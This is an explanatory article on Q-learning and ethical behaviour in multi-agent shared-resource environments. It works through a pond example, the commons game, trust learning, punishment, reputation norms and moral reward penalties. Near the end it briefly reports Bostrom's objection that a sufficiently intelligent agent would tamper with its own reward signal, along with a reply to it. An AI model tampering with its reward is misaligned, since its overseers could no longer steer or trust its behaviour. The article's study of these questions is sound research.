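# Q-learning and ethical behaviour in shared-resource environments

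## How Q-learning works, and what can go wrong when agents share a resource

Q-learning is a method by which a computer program learns, through trial and error, how much long-term reward to expect from each action in each situation. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, receives numerical rewards and penalties for its actions. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it tries different ones, keeps track of the rewards that follow, and comes to prefer the actions that led to the highest rewards.

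Ethical questions arise when several agents draw on the same pasture, fishery or power supply. An agent may benefit by taking what a neighbour needs, driving the neighbour away or exhausting the resource. Researchers in machine ethics, who study how to make machines behave ethically, have worked on such settings more than on most others. In their systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that fair sharing among several agents was the only family of test problems widely used in the literature. It remains an open question whether agents can learn to avoid these wrongs from rewards and penalties alone, without rules that forbid them.

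### A pond with two fishers

Suppose an agent and its neighbour share a pond that holds three fish. If they remove at most two fish in a step, the pond refills before the next step. If they remove all three, it stays empty permanently. The neighbour always takes one fish per step and does not learn. The agent can share the pond, taking one fish for a reward of 1. It can drive the neighbour off and take two fish, for a reward of 1.5 after a penalty of 0.5 for the chase. Or it can take all three before the neighbour fishes, for a reward of 3, after which neither can catch any more fish.

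The condition of the pond, full or empty, is the *state*. The agent's way of choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth relative to the same reward now. At γ = 0.4, a fish in the next step is worth 0.4 of a fish now, and a fish in the step after that is worth 0.16. A reward of r in every step forever is therefore worth r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

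| The agent's policy | Reward | Worth at γ = 0.4 | Worth at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1 each step | 1.67 | 10 |
| Drive the neighbour off, take two | 1.5 each step | 2.5 | 15 |
| Take all three | 3, once | 3 | 3 |

The agent empties the pond at γ = 0.4, but at γ = 0.9 it preserves the pond and shuts the neighbour out. The switch comes at γ = 0.5, where 1.5/(1 − γ) = 3. Making the agent more patient can therefore protect the fish, but no discount factor makes it share, because 1.5 a step is more than 1 a step however much the future counts. Sharing would earn more than shutting the neighbour out only if the penalty for driving it off were greater than 1.

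### The update rule

The agent starts without any of these sums. It keeps a table with one number, the Q-value Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′, it corrects that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for the new state, which is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. The bracket is the difference between the target and the old entry, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference the agent corrects in each update.

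Suppose the entries for a full pond are 1 for sharing, 2 for driving the neighbour off and 3 for taking everything, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The agent happens to drive the neighbour off and receives 1.5. The pond refills, so the highest entry for the new state is 3, and the target is 1.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.2. The update moves the old entry halfway to the target, from 2 to 3.1, so driving the neighbour off now has the highest entry. With γ = 0.4, the same experience gives a target of 2.7 and a new entry of 2.35, so taking everything still has the highest entry.

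If the agent keeps learning long enough with γ = 0.9, the three entries settle at 14.5, 15 and 3. Sharing gets 14.5 rather than the 10 in the table above because a Q-value covers one action followed by the best policy from then on. Here the agent shares once for 1 fish and then drives the neighbour off for ever, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. The entries for sharing and exclusion differ by only 0.5, the difference in immediate reward, because both actions leave the pond full, although the choice makes a large difference to the neighbour.

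To learn any of this, the agent must sometimes take an action that does not look best. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value.

### When the table converges

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table entries converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The world must have finitely many states and actions. The chances of moving from one state to another, and the average reward, must depend only on the current state and action, and rewards must stay within fixed bounds. The agent must keep a separate table entry for every state-action pair and try every action in every state infinitely often. For each pair, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Setting α to 1/(n +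 1) on the nth try satisfies this. Such steps are large enough in total to undo any bad starting guess, yet shrink fast enough for chance variation to average out.

The requirement for endless trials is hard to meet in the pond. Once an agent empties the pond, it can learn nothing more about a full one until the experimenter restocks it. The theorem allows such restarts, but to meet its condition the agent has to ruin the pond and chase the neighbour repeatedly, which is tolerable in a simulation but rarely elsewhere. The theorem also applies only to the reward as written, so in the pond at γ = 0.9, an agent that converges perfectly learns to shut the neighbour out.

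The proof helps explain when the guarantee fails. Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each experience on a card that records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Drawing from the growing deck produces an artificial world, and the agent's current table holds exactly the optimal values for that world. As the deck grows, the artificial world comes to match the real one, but only if all the cards describe the same real world.

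### From a table to a network

A table is impractical when the state is an image. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced it with a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN). The network took the last four frames of a video game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and returned one Q-value for each available action. The target is the same as in the table version, but instead of overwriting an entry, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's estimate. Because all states share those weights, the agent can make a reasonable guess in a situation it has never met, but a correction in one situation can also distort its estimates in others.

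Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so they make poor training data. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the most recent million frames of experience and trained on small random batches of them, a technique called experience replay. Using the same design and training settings for seven Atari games, their agent beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. The method had no proof of convergence. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge when its values are not stored in a table, and Mnih and colleagues acknowledged earlier work in which networks trained with Q-learning diverged.

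Because game scores vary widely in scale, Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training. They noted that the agent then cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones. In the pond, this clipping would make all three actions give a reward of 1. Sharing and exclusion would tie, and emptying the pond would come last at any discount factor above 0. If a designer set a severe penalty for one wrong and a mild penalty for another, clipping would make the two penalties equal.

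### When the neighbour learns too

The pond is a small *common-pool resource*. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) describe such resources as ones where it is difficult or impossible for users to keep one another out, and where whatever one user takes leaves slightly less for the rest. Fisheries, groundwater, grazing land and irrigation systems are examples. A renewable resource has a stock (here, the three fish) and a flow (here, the two fish that the pond can replace each step). A user who takes more than the flow keeps the whole catch but bears only part of the loss. The 0.5 that the agent loses for the chase represents the difficulty of keeping others out.

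Resources like this tend to create a *social dilemma*, in which the choice that is best for each agent individually leaves all of them worse off. Suppose the neighbour is also a learner with the same options, and ignore the chase for now. At γ = 0.4, two agents that always share get 1.67 each. If one takes everything while the other tries to share, the first gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If both try to take everything and split the catch, each gets 1.5. Each agent therefore gets more by trying to take everything, whatever the other does, yet two agents that do this get less than two that share. These payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player example, where taking everything corresponds to defecting and sharing to cooperating.

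With two learners, the pond is a Markov game in which the agents act at the same time, change a shared state and each receive their own reward. The simplest way to train them is to let each run Q-learning on its own experience and treat the other as part of the environment. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) surveys such independent learners and shows that they need far fewer Q-values. If seven agents have six actions each and track only their own, they need 42 Q-values per state in total. A single agent that tracks every combination of everyone's actions needs 6⁷, or 279,936.

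Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer holds when the neighbour is learning too. Suppose the agent has learned what sharing is worth beside a neighbour who takes one fish, and the neighbour then learns to take two. If the agent shares now, the two of them take three fish and the pond is dead. The same action that used to bring one fish and a full pond now brings one fish and nothing afterwards. In Watkins and Dayan's picture, the deck now holds cards from two different ponds. The chance of moving from one state to the next no longer depends only on the state and the agent's own action, but also on what the neighbour has learned so far. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which this happens.

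Exploration makes matters worse. If each of n agents acts at random with probability ε, then at least one of them does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With twelve agents and ε = 0.1, this happens on 72 per cent of steps. Matignon and colleagues describe a cycle that can follow, in which an agent adapts to a neighbour's random move as if it were a change of policy, and the neighbour then adapts in response. Their survey covers only games in which all agents receive the same reward, so those learners only have to coordinate, whereas fishers sharing a pond also have opposed interests.

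The lost guarantee matters more in some games than in others. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Hu and Wellman found in 2003 that independent Q-learning converged in 20 per cent of trials on a grid game with a single equilibrium, against 100 per cent for Nash-Q, a variant in which each agent also models the others' Q-values. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning in self-play can converge to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. So learners without a general guarantee may still settle, and may even settle on cooperation, but the single-agent theorem can't show whether they will. Researchers still use independent learners because, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the approach is simple and copes with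 large numbers of agents.

### Three wrongs and how to measure them

*Harm*, in these settings, means leaving another agent worse off than if it had been left alone. *Exclusion* means keeping another agent from a resource it would otherwise use. *Resource damage* means taking so much that the resource recovers slowly or not at all. The three overlap, since driving the neighbour off harms the neighbour, and so does emptying the pond. But they do not always occur together. An agent that steals fish from the neighbour's basket does harm without excluding the neighbour from the pond or depleting it, and an agent alone at a pond can ruin it without excluding anyone.

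Harm is the hardest to put a number on, since it needs a baseline. An experimenter can count acts such as thefts, or compare what the neighbour earned with what it would have earned undisturbed, which in the pond is one fish a step. For the rest, Perolat and colleagues proposed a set of measures for whole groups, on the ground that no single number can track a system of agents with mixed motives. The simplest is efficiency, the total reward of all agents per step. Their measure of equality uses the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. For N agents with total rewards R₁ to R_N,

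E = 1 − ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ) / ( 2N Σᵢ Rᵢ )

so that E is 1 when all receive the same. The lower end of the scale needs care. When one agent takes everything, E is 1/N, which for two agents is 0.5 and not 0. The measure can also miss a single victim in a crowd. If eleven agents earn equal amounts and a twelfth earns nothing, E is still 0.92. The lowest share, meaning what the worst-off agent receives, drops to zero in that case, and it is the natural measure for anyone who holds to maximin, the principle of making the worst-off party as well off as possible.

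Perolat and colleagues measure resource damage by the average time at which agents collect their rewards. Agents that strip a resource early earn early and then earn nothing, so the average falls. The measure is indirect, because agents that hold back until the last step and then strip the resource score very well. Exclusion is measured by the time agents spend shut out. In the simulated commons, an agent can hit another with a beam that removes it from the game for 25 steps, and the "peace" measure is the average number of agents per step that are not removed in this way. An agent that has learned to keep away from a guarded patch does not count as excluded.

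A ten-step example at the pond, with the original neighbour who never learns, shows how the measures differ. The rewards are undiscounted, and the average time includes only agents that caught something.

| Over ten steps | Share | Drive the neighbour off | Take all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's total | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Neighbour's total (also the lowest share) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality, E | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
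| Average time of reward | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Steps the neighbour spends shut out | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The average time of reward alone doesn't distinguish exclusion from sharing. With equality (E) alone, a researcher could not tell a healthy pond controlled by one agent from a dead one. E would also be a perfect 1 if two learners grabbed at the same time and split the three fish.

### What "without hand-coded rules" can mean

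The claim that agents learn ethical behaviour "without hand-coded rules" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

It can mean that there is no enforced prohibition. The agent can still empty the pond or chase the neighbour, and any ethical consideration is only a number in the reward. A penalty for the chase, for example, makes it less attractive but doesn't prevent it. Much of the work that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed fits this description. They list 22 papers that change the reward function and 8 that change the policy. They describe many of these systems as adding an ethical reward to ordinary ones such as profit or efficiency. Other systems in their review treat ethics as a constraint, a limit that the policy must respect, and some of those require the agent to stay within it even during training.

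A stronger claim is that the reward contains no moral term. The agent is rewarded only with fish, as in the pond so far, so any restraint has to come from how the resource regrows and how the other agents respond. Perolat and colleagues trained their DQN agents this way, with apples as the only reward. In the pond, such an agent learns to spare the resource if it is patient enough, but it never learns to share.

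The most demanding reading is that no designer wrote any moral content at all. A penalty of 10 for chasing the neighbour fails this test, because somebody decided that chasing was wrong and set the penalty at 10. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, object to setting moral numbers by hand. They give the example of a medical delivery drone with a penalty of 10 for each minute's delay, and ask why the figure should be 10 rather than 50 and whether it would work anywhere else. They cite experiments in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a working reward function for a four-by-four grid. They propose computing the reward from models that specialists already use. For a drone crossing a game reserve, they used a standard ecological model of predator and prey numbers to work out how far each flight path would disturb the wildlife. The programmer then no longer has to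 tune individual penalties, but people still make the moral choices. Rigley and colleagues accept that the ethical principles still come from people, and somebody also chose the ecological model and set the reward of 50 for reaching the destination.

The three readings do not form a single scale. An agent can learn its reward by watching a human expert, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Its reward then has moral content that no designer wrote, and the moral judgement is the expert's. Conversely, a designer can reward an agent only for fish and have the software block any attempt to take the third one. That agent obeys a hand-coded rule but has no moral term in its reward.

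## The view that self-interested learners can find restraint unaided

If sparing a resource pays off for an agent in the long run, the agent may learn to spare it without any moral instruction. Designers then don't have to decide how bad it is to strip a pasture and turn that judgement into a penalty, and there is no moral bonus for the agent to exploit. The patient agent at the pond preserved the fish this way, although it had only one neighbour, which never learned. Some researchers think that whole groups of learners can also develop restraint when each is rewarded only for its own harvest.

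The argument goes back to Perolat and colleagues, who started from a puzzle in economics. Standard game theory predicts that self-interested users will ruin a resource they share, yet real communities often preserve theirs. The usual explanation is that people can bargain, build consensus and appeal to local officials. The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained could do none of this, so they could learn restraint only by trial and error. The researchers concluded that trial and error may be a powerful way to achieve sustainable use, and that human sophistication may matter less than people had assumed.

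### The commons game

Perolat and colleagues put their DQN agents on a grid where apples grow and are the only reward. Each agent sees a window of 20 by 21 squares. The probability that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
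| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | No regrowth in that episode |

An episode lasts about 1,000 steps, after which the map resets. Picking a few apples from a dense patch barely reduces later harvests, because the apples soon grow back. Regrowth is ten times slower when only one or two apples are left, and once the last apple is taken, nothing grows back in that patch for the rest of the episode.

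Hitting a rival with the beam removes it for 25 steps, but the shooter gets no reward for the hit and the target gets no penalty. The target misses the apples it would have picked in that time, and the shooter spends a few moments chasing and aiming.

With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple ten steps away was worth 0.90 of an apple now, so these agents had good reason to let a dense patch recover. An agent alone on a small map learned to do this and came close to the best possible policy.

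### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Learning went differently in a group. Apples stayed plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes. At first the agents moved at random and picked whatever they came across, which already brought the total harvest close to its peak. They gradually learned to head for dense patches, and they soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit.

From about episode 900, the agents' growing skill let them harvest so fast that the apples had no time to regrow, and about 500 steps into an episode none were left. At the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. Impatience can't be the whole explanation, because a single agent with the same discount factor harvested sustainably. In a group, an agent that leaves an apple to seed others will probably lose it to a rival.

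Recovery began with fighting, around episode 1500. When apples were very scarce, an agent that removed a rival could take the apples the rival would have taken, so firing the beam became worthwhile. Agents first learned to fire in these conditions, then began to do so when apples were increasingly abundant. The number of agents in play fell steadily, while the total harvest and the sustainability measure recovered to slightly above their original levels. The stock now lasted the whole episode.

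This could have happened without the agents becoming any more restrained, because fewer of them were harvesting at once. For example, if each of twelve agents is hit after every 50 steps of play and then spends 25 steps off the map, the orchard has to support only eight harvesters at a time on average.

Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam. These agents often emptied the map before the episode ended, and their final sustainability score was considerably lower. Apple regrowth and long training were therefore not enough to restore the stock. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar collapse in Harvest, a related apple-gathering game. The total reward of its independent baseline learners peaked early, then fell and settled far below that peak. Equality among these learners was high, but hardly any apples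 were left at the end of a game.

### Sustainability through exclusion

A further experiment shows a drawback of the recovery. Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven depleted the rest of the map. The armed agent collected more apples than the others did, from a smaller area. Perolat and colleagues note that lobster fishers and other fishing communities have also divided their waters into territories.

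In the other experiment all twelve agents had the beam, and the maps differed in how easy it was to defend a region. Where walls left a single entrance to each region, one agent could shut the rest out, and inequality was high. With extra entrances or no inner walls, an early lead gave no lasting advantage. Even with single entrances, the other agents caught up with the first to learn exclusion if all regions were equally fertile, but they never caught up if one region had denser apples that regrew faster.

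Perolat and colleagues also compared the average harvests of agents that fire the beam and agents that don't, for different mixtures of the two. Late in training, firing brought a larger average harvest in every mixture. The only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice, was therefore the one in which every agent fires. Yet the total harvest was highest when seven agents did not fire and the rest did. Selfish incentives led to more exclusion than was needed to maximise the group's harvest.

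Selfish learning prevented resource damage here, but it did so by excluding agents. How unfair this was depended on the map. On open ground, the time-outs may have worked as crude rationing, in which everyone lost turns but the average agent still collected more apples than during the collapse. In the rich walled region, one agent kept the best land. Each hit also harmed its target, at least for 25 steps.

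The agents learned the territorial behaviour themselves, but the designers gave them the weapon. Firing it had no penalty for the shooter except lost time, and its effects always wore off. The designers also restocked the orchard after every episode, so the agents could go through about 600 episodes of collapse before they began to recover, whereas a real fishery would not be restocked after it collapsed.

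### A trust value inside the agent

Removing rivals is only one way for selfish learners to avoid collapse. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, left the reward selfish and changed how each agent uses its experience. Their method, Emergent Trust Learning (ETL), adds a trust value T to an ordinary learner. It runs from −1 to 1 and records how well the agent has fared lately, without identifying other agents or exchanging messages with them. After each step it changes by

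a·s − b·d + c·(T̄ − T)

Here s measures how favourable the latest outcome was, d measures harm or unfairness, T̄ is a long-run average of trust, and a, b and c are weights. Suppose a and b are both 0.2, c is 0.1, current trust is 0.4 and the long-run average is 0.6. If the agent finds plenty of food (s = 1, d = 0), its trust rises to 0.62. If it finds none (s = 0, d = 1), its trust drops to 0.22.

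These numbers matter because the agent mostly repeats what has worked when the value is above 0.5 and its surroundings seem stable. Otherwise it experiments. The agent also raises its exploration rate by 10 per cent per step, up to 0.9, when its trust swings widely, and lets the rate decay slowly when trust is steady.

Chen and colleagues tested ETL in a four-floor tower with one agent on each floor. A platform with four units of food descends from the top, and each agent may take zero, one or two units. After every round the agents move to random floors. An agent's reward is the food it eats, or −1 if its hunger reaches the limit.

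If everyone takes one unit, all four agents eat every round. If everyone takes two when they can, the top two floors eat and the bottom two get nothing. Because floors are assigned at random, greedy agents still average one unit a round, the same as sharers, but they go hungry half the time and may starve. A single greedy agent among three sharers averages 1.75 units, because it gets two on any of the top three floors and one at the bottom. The tower is therefore a social dilemma, like the pond with two learners.

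Ordinary tabular Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.95, never reached stable cooperation in the tower. ETL kept its success rate above 90 per cent, which Chen and colleagues describe as near-perfect survival. However, the rate was high and flat from the start of training, so it may have been partly due to the initial settings, and Chen and colleagues themselves mention a favourable starting point. To test this, they forced all agents to take two units for the first 200 episodes, during which almost every attempt failed. Once the agents could choose for themselves, success climbed back above 90 per cent after about 3,000 episodes, which is better evidence of learning than the flat curve.

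Chen and colleagues also ran ETL in a grid world where harvested tiles need time to recover. Averaged over 30 runs, ETL agents clashed less often over tiles, exhausted fewer of them and finished with more of the resource intact than the same learner without the trust value. Because only the trust mechanism differed, this comparison isolates its effect more cleanly than the tower experiment does. They plot the differences as curves but don't state their size.

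ETL reduced resource damage in the grid and harm from starvation in the tower. Its effect on exclusion is less clear. Chen and colleagues say returns were more evenly spread, but they report no measure of equality. Fewer clashes could mean that agents took turns or that some had learned to keep away.

Chen and colleagues describe cooperation in these games as emergent because the agents receive no reward for it. But the designers decided which outcomes count as support or harm, how much each changes trust, and where the thresholds lie. It is also unclear why a trusting agent should value one unit of food above two when the reward for two is higher. Chen and colleagues say that high trust encourages moderation, but they do not trace that effect through the agent's value estimates. Without that analysis, it is hard to tell how much of the restraint the agents learned and how much came from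 the decision rule.

### Punishment and the choice of partners

The beam in the commons game could hit anyone, including an agent that harvested carefully. Punishment aimed at wrongdoers might achieve more with less harm, but everyone benefits when somebody punishes a defector, and each agent would rather leave that burden to somebody else. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

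*Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether reputation and partner choice could lead agents to cooperate. Five DQN agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and each experiment was run 20 times. After a round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment) or a player in another game (third-party punishment). Cooperating raised an agent's public reputation by 1, and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In some runs, agents also chose their partners by reputation and could not refuse a partner that had chosen them.

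Punishing took 10 units of reward from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target had defected, the punisher received 7 units under one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 under the other, for a net gain of 2.

When punishing a defector lowered the punisher's payoff by a net 3, no population learned to punish and all of them ended in defection, whether or not agents could choose partners. But when punishing raised the payoff by a net 2, every population learned to cooperate. The hope that a good reputation would make up for the loss from punishing was therefore not borne out in these experiments, although a smaller loss might have given a different result.

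Under the profitable scheme, agents in populations that relied on direct punishment often punished cooperators at first, which left little reason to cooperate. From about episode 140 they learned that punishing defectors was profitable, and around episode 350 cooperation rose sharply. Punishment then became rare because few defectors remained. With so little punishment, about 10 per cent of agents kept defecting.

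Third-party punishment brought more cooperation, and combining it with direct punishment brought the most. But these populations never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly that agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Since every mistaken punishment costs the pair 13 units, the populations with the most cooperation also had the lowest total reward. Direct punishment with a choice of partners produced the highest total. Choosing partners also smoothed out the cycles of free-riding and punishment that otherwise appeared.

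Of the three wrongs, this arrangement mainly reduces harm, because agents stop exploiting their partners. It allows some exclusion, since agents with poor reputations attract fewer partners, though each still plays at least the games it chooses itself. The experiments do not test resource damage because the prisoner's dilemma has no stock to deplete.

It is debatable whether the reward in the successful runs was still selfish. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the reward for punishing a defector to property that a society lets the punisher seize from the wrongdoer. The comparison fits poorly because the wrongdoer loses 3 units and the punisher receives 12. At least 9 units must come from somewhere else, such as a public bounty or an inner satisfaction programmed by the designer. Dasgupta and Musolesi acknowledge that the environment's rules also determine who counts as a wrongdoer. Their agents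 therefore learned when to enforce a norm that was built into the environment, along with the reward for enforcing it.

### Reputation under a fixed norm

*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) keeps the reward closer to pure self-interest. It studies indirect reciprocity, in which an agent that helps one partner may later receive help from another that knows its reputation. The agents play a donation game, in which one agent, the donor, can give up an amount c so that its partner gains a larger amount b. In a single round, the donor always does better by refusing. An observer then labels the donor good or bad according to a fixed social norm, and every agent can see the label. Four well-known norms differ in how they judge each act.

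| Norm | Gives to a good partner | Gives to a bad partner | Refuses a good partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SternJudging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| SimpleStanding | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| ImageScoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Smit and Santos simulated 50 tabular Q-learners in two groups, one of 45 and one of 5. Each agent could see whether its partner was good or bad and whether they belonged to the same group. Each run lasted 250,000 interactions, and Smit and Santos repeated every simulation 50 times.

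The agents did not plan ahead. When an agent received a donation, it credited the benefit to its last action as a donor. If b = 10, c = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, an agent's Q-value for giving falls from 0 to −0.1 after it gives once. The value then rises to 0.91 if the next donor it meets gives to it, but only to −0.09 if that donor refuses. Giving becomes attractive if agents who give tend to receive, which depends on the norm.

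SternJudging worked best. With a benefit ten times the cost, it consistently brought the learners close to the levels of cooperation and fairness that Smit and Santos had calculated for an ideal population. They measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. Several other norms should in theory have supported fair cooperation but did not do so among learners, so Q-learning did not always reach a good equilibrium even when one existed.

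This success seems to conflict with a result from Dasgupta and Musolesi. When they removed punishment and partner choice and left agents with only reputations and memories of past moves, everyone defected. The two games differ, but the rules for assigning reputations may explain much of the difference in results. Without punishment, reputation in their experiment simply rises with cooperation and falls with defection, much like ImageScoring, so an agent that refuses to help a defector harms its own reputation. Under SternJudging, the same refusal earns a good reputation, so agents can protect themselves from defectors without that harm. In the calculations of Smit and Santos, using ImageScoring within groups made cooperation break down entirely.

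The choice of norm also affects who benefits. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, tested a mixed norm that applied SternJudging within groups and ImageScoring between them. Some populations learned to cooperate fairly under it, but in many others only the majority benefited from cooperation. The two groups had identical abilities and payoffs, so the inequality came from the norm, the group sizes and the course of learning. In the theoretical analysis, a majority that always refuses to give makes cooperation by the minority unstable, but a minority that always refuses does not destabilise cooperation by the majority.

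Under a good norm, indirect reciprocity can prevent an unfair division between groups and make refusals of help rare. It works because agents withhold help from those with bad reputations, which in a shared fishery could easily turn into exclusion. The donation game also has no resource that agents could exhaust.

In these experiments the reward contained only the agent's own costs and benefits, and the moral content was in the public labels. The designers chose the norm, made every reputation visible to all and kept errors at about 1 per cent. When benefits were lower relative to costs, even SternJudging was less reliable, and the outcome depended heavily on the agents' initial Q-values. Smit and Santos could make cooperation more likely by starting some agents with Q-values that already favoured helping partners in good standing.

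## The view that moral rewards can teach agents not to harm a partner

Smit and Santos left the reward selfish and put the moral content into public labels, but many other researchers put it into the reward itself. The designer decides which acts or outcomes are bad and how many points to deduct for each, and the agent learns by trial and error how to behave. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) explain in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that, on this approach, moral good and evil are just further goals that a user can specify. A designer can therefore express them as a reward, either separately or combined with the reward for the task, and leave the rest to standard learning methods. They call this sensible but very general, and complain that it is not always clear what would make the resulting behaviour moral. With only two agents, one modest test is whether the learner stops making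 its partner worse off.

### The case against fixing the rules in advance

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, made an early case for this approach by comparing it with systems that reason from rules. One such system is a robot that checks each order against a list of conditions, such as whether carrying it out would violate a principle. The robot refuses orders it can prove are unsafe, but it cannot reason about a danger that nobody encoded. Another system, MedEthEx, gives advice on medical dilemmas. It learns from sample cases which duties should override others, but its designers still have to supply the duties. Abel and colleagues expect fixed principles like these to fail in some situations the designers did not foresee.

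One clear advantage of rules is that designers can formally verify a system built on explicit principles, as *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out. This matters to anyone worried about malfunctions. The same paper lists poor adaptability among the weaknesses of such systems. A learning agent can adjust when its circumstances change, but it lacks that formal verification.

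Abel and colleagues propose an agent that does not know at the start what is ethical. It assigns probabilities to several candidate reward functions, one of which is true, and revises those probabilities as it observes or questions people. They illustrate this with Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd problem from Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent thinks it equally likely that the ethical act is baking someone a cake or killing three people. The reward is 1 for baking if baking is ethical, 3 for killing if killing is ethical, and 0 for a wrong choice. The expected value is therefore 0.5 for baking at once and 1.5 for killing at once. Asking first carries no penalty and lets the agent choose correctly, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

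The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the agent could not ask, it would kill, because the problem includes no penalty for killing wrongly. In a second problem, Burning Room, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether the owner values the object or the robot more. Asking carries a penalty of 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. On their figures, however, the long, safe route is worth 5.7 whatever the owner prefers, while asking is worth at most 5.2 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.0 if the owner prefers the object. Asking is therefore better only if the robot already thinks the owner is more than 62.5 per cent likely to prefer the object.

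Both agents plan with a known model of their problem instead of using Q-learning, and this affects safety. Abel and colleagues argue that their agent would never perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because it considers how bad the outcome could be before it acts. A Q-learner that starts with an empty table cannot foresee that an act carries a penalty, so it learns this by committing the act.

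The difference also affects Abel and colleagues' reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who objected that a sufficiently intelligent agent would tamper with its own reward signal. They answer that an agent that knows its reward function will plan using that function and gain nothing from tampering. Ordinary Q-learning learns from the rewards it receives, so their answer does not apply to it.

### Penalties at the pond

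In the pond with three fish, the designer has to penalise two kinds of harm before the agent will share. At γ = 0.4, an agent rewarded only with fish, less 0.5 for each chase, empties the pond. Subtracting a further 1.6 for emptying it lowers the value of that act to 1.4. The agent then drives the neighbour off instead, because that is worth 2.5 and sharing is worth only 1.67, so the penalty has replaced resource damage with exclusion. A second penalty, of 0.6 for every step in which the agent drives the neighbour off, lowers the reward for that act from 1.5 to 0.9 a step. Driving the neighbour off forever is then worth 0.9/(1 − 0.4) = 1.5, which is less than sharing is worth.

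| Worth at γ = 0.4 | No moral penalty | Penalty for emptying | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Drive the neighbour off, take two | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Take all three | 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The agent will still sometimes empty the pond or chase the neighbour while it explores. If learning converges, the Q-values for a full pond settle at 1.67 for sharing, 1.57 for driving the neighbour off once and 1.4 for emptying the pond. The agent prefers sharing to driving the neighbour off by only 0.1. With a second penalty of 0.4 instead of 0.6, it would have kept chasing the neighbour.

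The right size for a penalty also depends on the agent's patience, set by the discount factor γ. The same two penalties work at γ = 0.9, where sharing is worth 10 and exclusion 9, but fail below about γ = 0.29, because a single haul worth 1.4 then exceeds the value of sharing forever.

With penalties like these, a designer needs a separate penalty for each wrong. Suppose the agent can also share the pond and then take the neighbour's fish from its basket. It would get two fish a step, worth 3.33, without incurring either penalty. In a more realistic environment, the list of penalties could become very long. *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, which can clean a room in "myriad unacceptable ways", such as breaking a vase or harming a cat.

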